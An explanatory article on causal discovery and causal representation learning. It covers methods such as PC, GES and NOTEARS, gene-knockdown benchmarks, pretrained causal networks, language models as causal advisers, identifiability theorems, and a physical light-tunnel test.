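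## Can an algorithm find the causes in a large data set?

Nastl and Hardt used published research and medical advice to decide which columns of their tables were causes. Nobody can do that for the roughly 20,000 genes of a human cell, because biologists don't yet know most of the causal relations among them. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the causal graph from data, for variables that researchers have already defined and measured. Its standard methods can recover the graphs of small simulated systems well, but in large gene experiments they have not reliably beaten much simpler statistics.

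### Why data can leave an arrow undirected

Suppose A causes B and B causes C:

A = noise

B = A + noise

C = B + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. A and C are correlated because A affects C through B. But among cases with the same value of B, knowing A doesn't help predict C, because C then varies only through its own noise. Statisticians call A and C conditionally independent given B.

A fork, in which B causes both A and C, can produce the same data. Let B have variance 2, let A = ½B + noise with variance ½, and let C = B + noise with variance 1. In both the fork and the chain, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and the covariances are 1 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. If all the noise follows a bell curve, these six numbers determine the whole distribution, so even unlimited observations can't distinguish the two systems. An experiment could, because raising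 A by one unit raises C by one unit in the chain but doesn't change C in the fork.

A collider, in which A and C both cause B, differs from a chain or fork because fixing B creates a dependence between A and C rather than removing one. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet a lawn, and they are independent of each other. But among days when the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

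Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. According to the survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026), observational data can in general identify only this class, not a single graph within it. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes, and only four of the graphs (the one with no arrows and the three colliders) have a class to themselves.

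### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, builds a graph from independence tests. Suppose the data record rain, the sprinkler, whether the lawn is wet and whether it is slippery:

1. Link every pair of variables, which gives six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. The link between rain and sprinkler goes.
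3. Repeat the tests while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. Rain and slipperiness are independent once wetness is fixed, as are the sprinkler and slipperiness, so both links go.
4. Look for two unlinked variables with a common neighbour. If the test that separated them did not hold that neighbour fixed, it is a collider, and both arrows point to it. Rain and sprinkler therefore both point to wetness.
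5. Direct any other link that has only one possible direction left. An arrow from slipperiness to wetness would create another collider, which step 4 would have found, so the arrow runs from wetness to slipperiness.

Here the algorithm finds every arrow. Given data from the chain or the fork, it would return A – B – C with no directions.

The result depends on assumptions that *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) lists as common to most of the field: the graph has no cycles, there are no hidden confounders, and every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. The last assumption, called faithfulness, fails if a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it equally by another, because the drug then appears to have no effect. The result also requires unlimited data. With a real sample, some tests give the wrong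 answer. PC never restores a link it removes by mistake, and the error can cause it to give other links the wrong direction.

Other methods identify more arrows by assuming more about the mechanisms. LiNGAM, for example, assumes linear effects, no hidden confounders and noise that does not follow a bell curve. Under those conditions the data determine the whole graph.

### Scoring whole graphs

A second family of methods gives each graph a score and looks for the best one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and charges for complexity:

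score = log-likelihood − ½ × (number of parameters) × log(number of records)

Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no links and repeatedly adds the link that improves the score most. With 1,000 records from the chain, linking B and C raises the log-likelihood by about 549, linking A and B by 347, and linking A and C by 203. The score subtracts a penalty of 3.45 for each link. GES links B and C first, then A and B. Linking A and C as well would raise the log-likelihood by only about 0.5, less than the penalty, so GES stops adding links and checks whether removing any would improve the score. The collider scores about 203 lower than the chain. The chain and the fork get identical scores, so the score, like the independence tests, cannot distinguish between them.

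Checking every graph is impractical beyond small systems. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a computer that scored a billion of them a second would need more than 130 years. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) wrote in *DAGs with NO TEARS* that exact methods were limited to a few dozen variables. Greedy methods could handle thousands, but they weren't guaranteed to find the best graph from a finite sample.

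### Replacing the search with a smooth constraint

Zheng and colleagues removed the step-by-step search altogether. Their method, NOTEARS, stores the graph as a d × d table of numbers W, where d is the number of variables and each entry is the strength of one possible arrow. It predicts every variable as a weighted sum of the others and solves

minimise (squared prediction error) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights), subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

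The constraint excludes cycles. W∘W squares each entry, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. The exponential of a matrix M is I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, and each diagonal entry of the k-th power sums the weights of all k-step routes from a variable back to itself. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal. If the graph has no cycles, the first term contributes d and every later term contributes zero, so the expression equals zero.

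With two variables and arrows of strength 1 in both directions, the expression is about 1.09. Weakening one arrow to 0.1 reduces it to 0.01, and removing that arrow reduces it to 0. An optimiser can therefore follow the slope towards an acyclic graph and adjust all the arrows at once. NOTEARS increases the penalty for cycles until the value is nearly zero, then deletes the weakest arrows. It may find only a local optimum, although in tests on ten variables its solutions were close to the true optimum.

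The number of operations needed to evaluate the constraint grows with the cube of the number of variables. For 20,000 genes, each evaluation takes about 8 × 10¹² operations. A modern graphics processor can do this in seconds, but the optimiser needs many evaluations, and W would have 400 million entries to estimate.

In simulations with up to 100 variables, NOTEARS recovered densely connected graphs much better than a fast version of GES. Its only test on real data used the Sachs data, a standard set of measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in 7,466 human immune cells, for which biologists have agreed on a network of 20 arrows. Zheng and colleagues counted how many arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach that network. Both methods needed 22 corrections, two more than a graph with no arrows would have needed.

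### Variances that gave away the order

The simulations had a flaw, which was that variance tended to increase from cause to effect. In the chain above, the variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 because each variable inherits the variation of its causes and adds its own noise. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this happens in most simulated systems of the kind researchers were using. In their linear simulations, on average more than 94% of directed paths ran from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, so sorting the variables by variance nearly gave the causal order.

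NOTEARS is sensitive to this because it uses squared error. For A and B alone, the model A → B has a total error of 2, which is the variance of A plus the variance in B that A doesn't explain. The model B → A has a total error of 2.5, so the correct direction has the lower error. If A is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100. The totals become 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so the wrong direction now has the lower error.

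Reisach and colleagues designed a deliberately crude method, sortnregress, that sorts variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It performed as well as NOTEARS on the raw simulated data. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse and could not even recover the equivalence class. PC and GES-type methods don't depend on units in this way. In the Sachs data, variance agreed with the supposed causal order on 57% of paths, compared with 50% expected by chance.

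Rescaling leaves some clues to the causal direction. In the chain, the correlation between neighbouring variables rises from 0.71 for A and B to 0.82 for B and C. Reisach and colleagues found that using such increases to infer the direction of simulated chains works better than chance.

Other researchers have since designed generators that avoid these patterns, but evaluation has changed slowly. Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. A fifth tested their methods only on purely synthetic data. Most of the real data sets had 20 variables or fewer, and among papers that used real data, 35% used only the Sachs data. Fewer than one paper in ten checked whether the learned model predicted the effects of interventions.

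### A test on hundreds of genes

Experiments can show which way an arrow points when observational data can't. Brouillard and colleagues cite a result that intervening separately on every variable but one is enough to identify the graph, and often fewer interventions are enough. Biologists can now intervene on genes on a large scale. They use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of one chosen gene in each cell (a knockdown), then measure the activity of the cell's other genes.

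*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) turned two such experiments into a benchmark. Each covers about 163,000 cells, of which roughly 11,000 had no knockdown. One uses a leukaemia cell line with knockdowns of 622 genes, and the other a retinal cell line with knockdowns of 383. Nobody knows the true graph, so *CausalBench* compares the predicted arrows with databases of known interactions and with data from a fifth of the cells, which were held back for testing.

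The held-back cells provide two scores. The first is how far knocking down gene A shifts the distribution of gene B's activity, averaged over all predicted arrows from A to B. The second, the false omission rate, is how often knocking down A changes B when the method predicted no path from A to B. A method that predicts only a few strong arrows does well on the first score and badly on the second. Neither score distinguishes a direct effect from one that passes through other genes.

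Methods that used the knockdown data did no better than methods that used only untreated cells. GIES, the version of GES designed for interventions, did not outperform GES. GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others and is not based on causal theory, ranked first in the combined ranking for the leukaemia cells. Sortnregress came first for the retinal cells and third for the leukaemia cells, so sorting by variance was useful on real data too.

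Scale explains some of this. Most of the causal methods, including PC, GES and GIES, could not process all the genes within the benchmark's computing limits, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on separate subsets and merged the results. Splitting the genes creates hidden confounders, because a gene in one subset may be the common cause of two genes in another. NOTEARS could process the full set but still ranked below GRNBoost and sortnregress. Gene networks also contain feedback loops, which PC, GES and NOTEARS assume do not exist.

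*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested six methods on simulated cells, whose true graph is known, and on real melanoma cells. Each method's score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found, and gives more weight to the first. On simulated networks of ten genes without measurement noise, the two best methods scored about 0.9. One of them, a neural method called DCDI, did not finish within 48 hours on more than 50 genes. The score of another method, GIES, fell from 0.76 on the ten-gene networks to 0.30 on a harder set with 40 genes. The methods performed unreliably on the melanoma data, partly because of noise and the difficulty of scaling.

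Sprengel and Velten also included a simple method that had done very well on CausalBench. It ranks pairs of genes by how much knocking down one changes the average activity of the other. CausalBench's first score measures nearly the same thing, so the method's success there is unsurprising. The method also did well because a knockdown shows a gene's total effects directly, much as a randomised trial does for a drug. A graph would be more useful for separating direct from indirect effects and for predicting the effects of knockdowns that nobody has carried out.

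### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the effect of a new knockdown, a task that does not require a graph. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced a neural network that predicts the response to knocking down a gene never perturbed in its training data. The network outperformed an earlier neural model and two baselines, one that predicted no change and one that spread the effect linearly along an inferred gene network.

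Stronger baselines removed the advantage. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models, including five foundation models (large networks pretrained on general cell data), with deliberately simple alternatives. None of the seven did better. One of the linear alternatives describes each gene and each perturbation by a short list of numbers, G and P, and fits a single table of weights W between them:

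predicted activity = G × W × Pᵀ + b

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). *Systema* used an even simpler baseline, the average activity across all perturbed cells, which gives the same prediction for every new single-gene knockdown. Across ten data sets, simple averages of this kind performed about as well as GEARS and two other neural models. An average can do this when many knockdowns cause a similar general response in the cell. A model can then score well without learning anything specific to the gene.

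Researchers still disagree about which score to use. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites many benchmarks that agree with the negative result, but also several newer ones with measures on which foundation models do better. It concludes that "the jury is still out". Someone choosing a drug target needs to know which genes respond unusually to one knockdown, so a measure that ignores the response shared across knockdowns could be more relevant than average error.

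### Networks trained on simulated causal systems

PC, GES and NOTEARS start from scratch on every data set. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained neural networks to infer a graph directly from a table of data. *DAG-FM* (2026) describes the usual method. A program draws a random structural causal model, generates a data set from it and keeps its graph as the correct answer. After training on many such pairs, the network receives a new data set and estimates P(graph | data), the probability of each graph given the data.

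*Arrow* (2026) trains a network on more than 100 million simulated tasks with up to 100 variables and 2,000 records. The network predicts which variables are linked and puts all the variables in an order. Every link then points from an earlier variable to a later one, so the graph cannot contain a cycle. *FoundCause* (2026) also predicts where hidden confounders are likely. *DCD-PFN* (2026) notes that learning the full graph directly lacks guarantees of identifiability, so it first predicts each variable's Markov boundary, a smaller set of variables that contains everything needed to predict it.

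Training on more simulations does not change what observational data can identify, so the chain and the fork with identical distributions still fit the data equally well. If the training program produced such data from chains three times as often as from forks, the best possible network would give the chain a probability of 75%. That answer is useful only if chains are also three times as common in the real systems where the network is used. These methods assume that the simulations resemble reality in their graphs, mechanisms and noise. A network can also learn the variance patterns that Reisach and colleagues exposed.

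Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods, seven of them pretrained, on 1,200 simulated systems. Most of the systems are random, but 100 describe everyday operations, such as how households respond to wildfire smoke, and 100 use scientific formulas. The scores below are for observational data. They combine the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and 1 is perfect:

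| Method | Random systems | Everyday operations | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Regression in a random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The benchmark requires a direction for every arrow, which disadvantages methods like PC that leave some undirected. Even so, the best pretrained network clearly outperforms the older methods in all three groups. Once loaded, it takes about five seconds per graph, compared with 30 for NOTEARS.

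FoundCause lost its lead on 13 real data sets with published graphs, scoring 0.21 against 0.39 for CDFM and 0.34 for TabCausal. Nobody has fully verified the published graphs, so errors in them may partly explain the low scores, but all the methods were scored against the same graphs and their ranking still changed. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another pretrained approach, which improved greatly on synthetic data resembling its pretraining simulations but did less well on measurements from physical test devices and on realistic simulations of gene activity.

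Li and colleagues also checked whether the pretrained methods benefited from test systems that resembled their training data. The methods' lead shrank only modestly on types of system outside their documented training, which suggests that this overlap doesn't explain most of that lead.

More records improved accuracy only up to a point. On graphs with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Arrow's score peaked at around 1,000 to 2,000 records and then declined, perhaps because it had never trained on larger tables. Most methods also lost accuracy as the number of variables grew from 10 to 100, with Arrow's score falling to 0.21, though one network designed for large graphs improved.

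### Language models as advisers

A language model can supply information that the table does not contain. If a data set records altitude and temperature, and both follow a bell curve, researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which way the causal arrow points. Anyone who reads the column names knows that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Researchers therefore give a language model the names and descriptions of the variables and ask it for the direction of each pair, or for the whole graph. They can use its answers to rule out arrows or to choose among the graphs in an equivalence class. This assumes that the model's training text describes the relation correctly and that the relation also holds in the system under study.

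The resulting graph can be hard to interpret as evidence. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) points out that an arrow in it might come from the data, background knowledge, common scientific belief, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination. If an existing belief produced the arrow, the arrow can't show a scientist whether a new data set supports that belief.

These systems are also difficult to test because many benchmark graphs are available online, so a model may have memorised the answers, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026). Its proposed method treats each arrow a model suggests as an assumption that other evidence can overturn. If a suggestion conflicts with the independence tests or would create a cycle, the method exposes the conflict and may reject the suggestion. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional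 Support* (2025) is stricter, and argues that language models should have no part in deciding which arrows exist.

This kind of advice is likely to be best for well-studied genes, where biologists need it least. Chevalley and colleagues warn that even the curated interaction databases favour well-studied systems, and the scientific literature presumably does too. A language model can repeat what papers report about a famous cancer gene, but it has little to draw on for two genes that nobody has studied together.

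## When can causal variables be recovered from images, text or sensor readings?

PC, NOTEARS and the pretrained networks all start from a table of named variables. Causal representation learning has to find both the variables and the graph from pixels, words or sensor readings, and each sensor may pick up several processes. Most of its theory concerns identifiability, and so assumes unlimited data. Researchers have proved that the variables and graph can be fully recovered from several data sets recorded under different interventions, but ordinary photographs and text rarely meet the conditions of these proofs.

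### What counts as recovering a variable

In the formal problem, hidden variables z = (z₁, …, zₙ) follow a structural causal model, and a mixing function g turns them into the observed data:

x = g(z)

For a camera trap, z might include the animal's position, its posture and the brightness of the light, while x is a list of pixel values. The learner has to find both an encoder that turns x back into z and the causal graph of z, using only x and without knowing g.

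The data can't reveal the names, order or units of the hidden variables, so the usual definition of success ignores them. The encoder succeeds if each of its outputs is an invertible function of exactly one hidden variable:

ẑⱼ = hⱼ(z_π(j)), where π is some reordering of the variables

An encoder has recovered brightness if one of its outputs is the logarithm of brightness, but not if that output is brightness plus position. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that interventional data alone can at best recover each variable on an arbitrary scale. The recovered model therefore can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but it does preserve the strength of each causal influence, which the paper measures by how much the joint distribution changes when one arrow in the causal graph is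 cut.

A weaker goal is to recover variables in blocks. The encoder might separate the animal from the light but leave its position and posture mixed together. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this goal as often more realistic.

### Two sensors and a rotation

Suppose two sensors pick up the same two sources, z₁ and z₂, which are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1):

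x₁ = z₁ + z₂

x₂ = z₁ − z₂

Each reading has variance 2, and the covariance between them is 0. An analyst who doesn't know the equations could reasonably conclude that each sensor has a source of its own. Many other answers fit equally well, because for any angle θ the variables

u₁ = cos θ × z₁ + sin θ × z₂

u₂ = −sin θ × z₁ + cos θ × z₂

are also independent standard Gaussians. Plotted against each other, z₁ and z₂ form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. More readings fill in the cloud without showing where its axes are.

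Now add a second environment, in which an intervention raises the variance of z₁ to 4. Both readings then have variance 5, and their covariance is 3. The analyst can calculate the variance of any combination of the readings from these numbers:

| Combination | Variance, first environment | Variance, second environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| x₂ | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 16 | 4 |
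| x₁ − x₂ | 4 | 4 | 1 |

For u₁ the ratio is 1 + 3cos²θ, so it is largest when u₁ is z₁ and smallest when u₁ is z₂. The combinations with the largest and smallest ratios are x₁ + x₂ = 2z₁ and x₁ − x₂ = 2z₂. The analyst can find them from the two covariance matrices alone, by computing generalised eigenvectors, and so recover both sources up to order and scale. If the intervention had raised both variances to 4, the ratio would be 4 in every direction and the axes would again be undetermined.

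### What the impossibility results rule out

Linearly mixed sources are unusually hard to recover when they are Gaussian. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover them from a single data set. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which a large value of one coordinate restricts the other, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is generally not enough to recover the sources when the mixing is nonlinear.

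Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a particularly strong version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, there are infinitely many ways to scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. One way is to transform each variable so that it follows a standard Gaussian, rotate the results, and then reverse the first transformation. Applied to the uniform square, this gives another uniform square in which both coordinates are mixtures of the original ones. A method given only x cannot distinguish the original variables from the scrambled ones, because either set can produce the same data through a different mixing function.

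The theorem covers independent hidden variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Causal relations between the variables don't make the problem easier. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that one can always replace causally related variables with the independent noise terms that generated them and treat the causal model as part of the mixing function.

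These results apply to learners that allow any mixing function and have no information besides x. They don't rule out methods that make further assumptions about the world, provided those assumptions are true. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, use one such assumption on a single observational data set. They argue that if features do not affect one another, the range of values one can take should not depend on another's value, even when a common cause makes the features correlated. A scatter plot of two such features therefore fills a rectangle. Wang and Jordan prove identifiability from this property under further conditions, and some such condition is needed because the scrambled square is also a rectangle.

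### Interventions, views, time and sparsity

Most methods add information by comparing data sets, or parts of one data set, in which something has stayed the same:

| Extra information | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | The mechanisms of all variables except the one intervened on | Photographs of one scene before and after someone replaces the lamp |
| Paired views | The exact values of the shared variables | A photograph and its caption, or two photographs of one animal in different light |
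| Time series with known targets | How the other variables develop from one moment to the next | A video of a robot, with a log of what it acted on at each step |

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 existing identification results are special cases of one theorem about such comparisons. The encoder must keep enough information about the data, and part of its output must satisfy a known invariance that fails if that part includes anything else. In the sensor example, z₂ has variance 1 in both environments, whereas the variance of any rescaled mixture that includes z₁ changes between them. This makes it possible to find z₂ without knowing that an intervention caused the change. Invariant risk minimisation fits the same scheme, with the best classifier as the invariant.

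Yao and colleagues conclude that causal assumptions are often needed to find the graph but not the variables. Finding the variables still requires knowing which data sets share an invariance. Without finer comparisons, the learner recovers whatever stays constant as a single block. For instance, a photograph and its caption might share an animal's species and activity, and the learner could not separate species from activity using this pair alone.

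Paired views provide the most direct comparison but can be hard to collect. An ideal pair shows the same scene with the same noise before and after a change to one variable, which makes it a counterfactual. Two separate sets of photographs taken under different conditions are easier to get. Time series, such as video, fall somewhere between the two. A video can show one scene before and after an action, but other things in the scene change too, so the second frame isn't an exact counterfactual.

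Sparsity is a preference for simple explanations rather than extra data. At the true axes of the sensor example, the second environment changes one variance. At axes rotated by 45 degrees, it changes both variances to 2.5 and creates a covariance of −1.5. A learner that prefers few changes between environments would choose the true axes, in line with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Preferring few arrows can backfire, however. Suppose the temperature outside a house affects the temperature inside:

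inside = outside + noise

If the learner describes the house by the outside temperature and the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, these two variables are independent and the graph has no arrow. That description is simpler, but the inside temperature is not one of its variables.

### What one theorem assumes

The house also shows why the type of intervention matters. If one environment has more variable weather and another has more variable indoor noise, the outside temperature and the difference remain independent in both, so the data still fit the graph with no arrow. If a thermostat instead sets the inside temperature without regard to the weather, the inside and outside temperatures become independent, but the difference becomes correlated with the outside temperature. The thermostat is a perfect intervention, meaning that it cuts a variable off from all its causes.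 A perfect intervention on the difference could remove a dependence but not create one, so the graph with no arrow no longer fits.

von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable are enough to recover all the variables and their graph, even if the mechanisms and the mixing function are nonlinear and unknown. The learner must know which two data sets belong together, but not which variable they concern.

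The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. Take two data sets in which someone has set the brightness of a lamp in different ways. Every other mechanism and the mixing function are the same in both, so when one divides the density of an image in the first data set by its density in the second, everything cancels except the lamp:

p₁(x) / p₂(x) = q₁(brightness) / q₂(brightness)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two distributions of brightness. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, and their means are 1 and 0 respectively, the ratio q₁/q₂ is exp(brightness − ½). Its logarithm is the brightness minus one half, so calculating the ratio for every image would recover the variable. A classifier trained to tell the two data sets apart estimates the same ratio, but it would also pick up any other difference between them, such as images shifted by a few pixels because the camera moved.

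The full list of assumptions shows how much has to be true for the guarantee to hold:

| Assumption | For a camera | For a text corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All data sets share one mixing function and, apart from the interventions, the same mechanisms | Nobody moves, refocuses or replaces the camera, and nothing else about the scene's behaviour changes | Every source expresses the same content in the same way, with no house style |
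| The mixing adds no noise | The sensor has no grain, or the grain counts as hidden variables | A writer's random choice between synonyms counts as a hidden variable |
| The mixing is smooth and invertible | No object hides another, because two different scenes must never give the same image | Words would have to vary smoothly, and writers would have to leave nothing out |
| The learner knows the number of hidden variables | Someone has counted everything that can alter the image | Someone has counted everything that can alter the wording |
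| The variables are continuous, and every combination of values is possible | Brightness comes close, but species is a category | Topic and language are categories |
| The graph has no cycles, and the variables' noise terms are independent | If the weather affects both the light and the animal, it has to be one of the variables | If an election affects both topic and tone, it has to be one of the variables |
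| Effects never cancel exactly (faithfulness) | An automatic flash doesn't exactly make up for clouds | An editor doesn't exactly undo the effect of an author's mood |
| Each intervention is perfect and affects one variable directly | Someone sets the lamp without regard to anything else in the scene | Someone assigns the tone without regard to the topic, and leaves the facts alone |
| Each variable has at least one known pair of data sets | Someone records two lamp settings, and likewise for every other variable | Someone collects two corpora for every variable |
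| The ratio of the two distributions always rises or always falls | With bell curves, raising the average brightness works, but changing only its spread doesn't | The same applies to a continuous variable such as formality |
| The learner knows each distribution exactly | It has unlimited photographs | It has unlimited documents |

A laboratory with a fixed camera and controllable equipment could come close to meeting many of these conditions. Ordinary text fails several of them, however large the corpus. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still be possible when one fails, but it is no longer guaranteed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues themselves doubt that two interventions per variable are needed. They prove that for two hidden variables, data without interventions plus data from one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, unless the mechanisms happen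 to be finely tuned to one another.

### Weaker assumptions and fewer environments

Other theorems drop some of the requirements in the table. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) also uses two interventions per variable, but the learner does not need to know which data sets form a pair. If undisturbed data are available, faithfulness is not needed either. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, focus on the graph of the hidden variables. Under their conditions, the learner can reconstruct this graph from at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable, without knowing how many hidden variables there are.

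If each environment intervenes on only one variable, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to the number of variables, which makes collecting the data difficult when there are many. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, avoid this proportional growth by intervening on several variables at once. They assume that interventions hold variables at a fixed value and that the mixing function is linear and has no noise.

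Four environments, for example, can separate six hidden variables. Four environments form six pairs, so each variable can be held fixed in a different pair. If variable A is fixed in environments 1 and 2, it still varies in 3 and 4. Every other variable is fixed in at least one of those two, so A produces the only direction in which the readings vary in both. Similarly, 13 environments can separate 1,000 variables. The algorithm can infer which variables each environment fixes from the number of directions the environments share.

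Once the variables are recovered, Lee and colleagues find the graph by applying the calculation from the sensor example to them, using undisturbed data recorded at two noise levels. For the house, the calculation would return two combinations: the outside temperature alone, and the inside temperature minus the outside temperature. The inside and outside temperatures are already known by then, so we can tell from the presence of the outside temperature in the second combination that the arrow runs from outside to inside.

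They also calculate how the errors depend on the amount of data, which few papers in this field have done. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in the mixing function shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The only earlier error bound they know of, which covers interventions on single variables, shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it would take 16 times as much. If the number of hidden variables doubles, detecting arrows of the same strength in the graph takes about four times as much data. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how many readings to collect. The method also relies on directions in which the readings do not vary at all, which ordinary sensor noise would eliminate.

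In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) present a method that doesn't require designed interventions. It needs at least as many environments as hidden variables, and the strengths of the causal links must vary enough between environments. It also assumes that the causal model and the mixing are linear and that at most one noise term is Gaussian. Unlike an earlier method of this kind, it allows the noise distribution to differ between environments, as it might if laboratories used different instruments.

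Their method recovers the whole graph, but some variables remain mixed with their causes because the environments don't come from perfect interventions. The recovered version of a variable can include any multiple of a direct cause if that cause also directly affects everything the variable affects. In the house example, the method would find the arrow from outside to inside temperature, but the variable it recovers for "inside" might be the inside temperature minus half the outside temperature.

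### From a proof to an algorithm

An identifiability proof shows that any solution that fits the exact distributions perfectly must be the right one, but a solution that fits a finite sample fairly well may still be far from right. Suppose the intervention in the sensor example raised the variance of z₁ to 1.1 instead of 4. The proof would still hold, since the variance ratio would be 1.1 in one direction and 1 in the other. But with 1,000 readings from each environment, chance variation in the estimates is about as large as this difference, so the calculated axes would typically be off by nearly 20 degrees, compared with one or two degrees for a variance of 4.

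With images, the learner also has to estimate a complicated distribution before it can compare environments. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) compares them through the score, which is the slope of the logarithm of the density. In simulations with eight hidden variables, linear causal relations and one perfect intervention per variable, its method recovered the variables almost perfectly but made mistakes in the graph:

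| Samples | Wrong arrows, exact scores | Wrong arrows, estimated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.36 | 4.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 2.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

Even for this small linear system, estimating the scores roughly tripled the number of wrong arrows at 5,000 samples. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, which tests a related method, reports that the practical bottleneck is estimating score differences.

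Searching through candidate models can be harder than fitting them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their two-variable theorem by training a separate neural model for each combination of a possible graph and an assignment of interventions to variables, four models in all. The correct model usually fitted held-out data best, and it was the only one that recovered the variables. With ten variables in a fixed causal order, the same approach would require about 10²⁰ models. They call this search intractable even for a moderate number of variables and suggest replacing it with continuous optimisation, which could stop at a wrong solution. Even the simpler linear methods have mostly been tested on small problems. Chen and colleagues ran their simulations with two to seven hidden variables and 1,000 samples per environment.

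Neural methods usually minimise a sum of two terms:

task loss + λ × violation of the causal constraint

The training task might be to reconstruct the image, match two views of it or fill in a missing part. Identifiability researchers focus on the constraint, but the task determines which information the network keeps. If the background takes up most of an image's pixels, a reconstruction loss rewards the network mainly for reproducing the background, even when the variable of interest describes a small animal. Li and colleagues compared several tasks on the CausalVerse benchmark and found that a constraint's effect depended strongly on the task.

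Someone who has trained several such models also needs a way to choose among them without seeing the true variables. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods that try to separate hidden factors without labels. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some of the models were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true labels. Those methods lacked the extra environments that later theorems use. Extra environments allow some checks, such as testing how well a model predicts the effects of an intervention held back from training. This can expose a poor model, but it cannot confirm that the camera stayed still or that each intervention affected only one variable.

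## Do causal representation methods work on real data?

Researchers usually test a new causal representation method on simulated data that satisfy its assumptions. Testing it on real data requires a physical system whose hidden variables are already known. Only a few such tests exist, all recent. In the most direct one, three methods failed to recover the five settings of a simple optical device. On realistic simulated scenes, most methods captured much of the information about the hidden variables but did not separate the variables from one another.

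### A tunnel with five controls

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel. It is one of the causal chambers, small laboratories built to test algorithms on physical systems with known causes. A lamp shines through two polarising filters into a camera. Other sensors measure the light at three points, the current drawn by the lamp and the filter angles. A computer controls the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two filters. These five controls serve as the hidden variables, so the researchers can compare what a method finds with the settings the computer used.

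The physics is simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the image is overexposed. The filters scale the light by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles, so turning one filter 60 degrees away from the other cuts the light to a quarter. No two combinations of settings give the same image, and a small neural network can closely reproduce the camera's images from the five settings.

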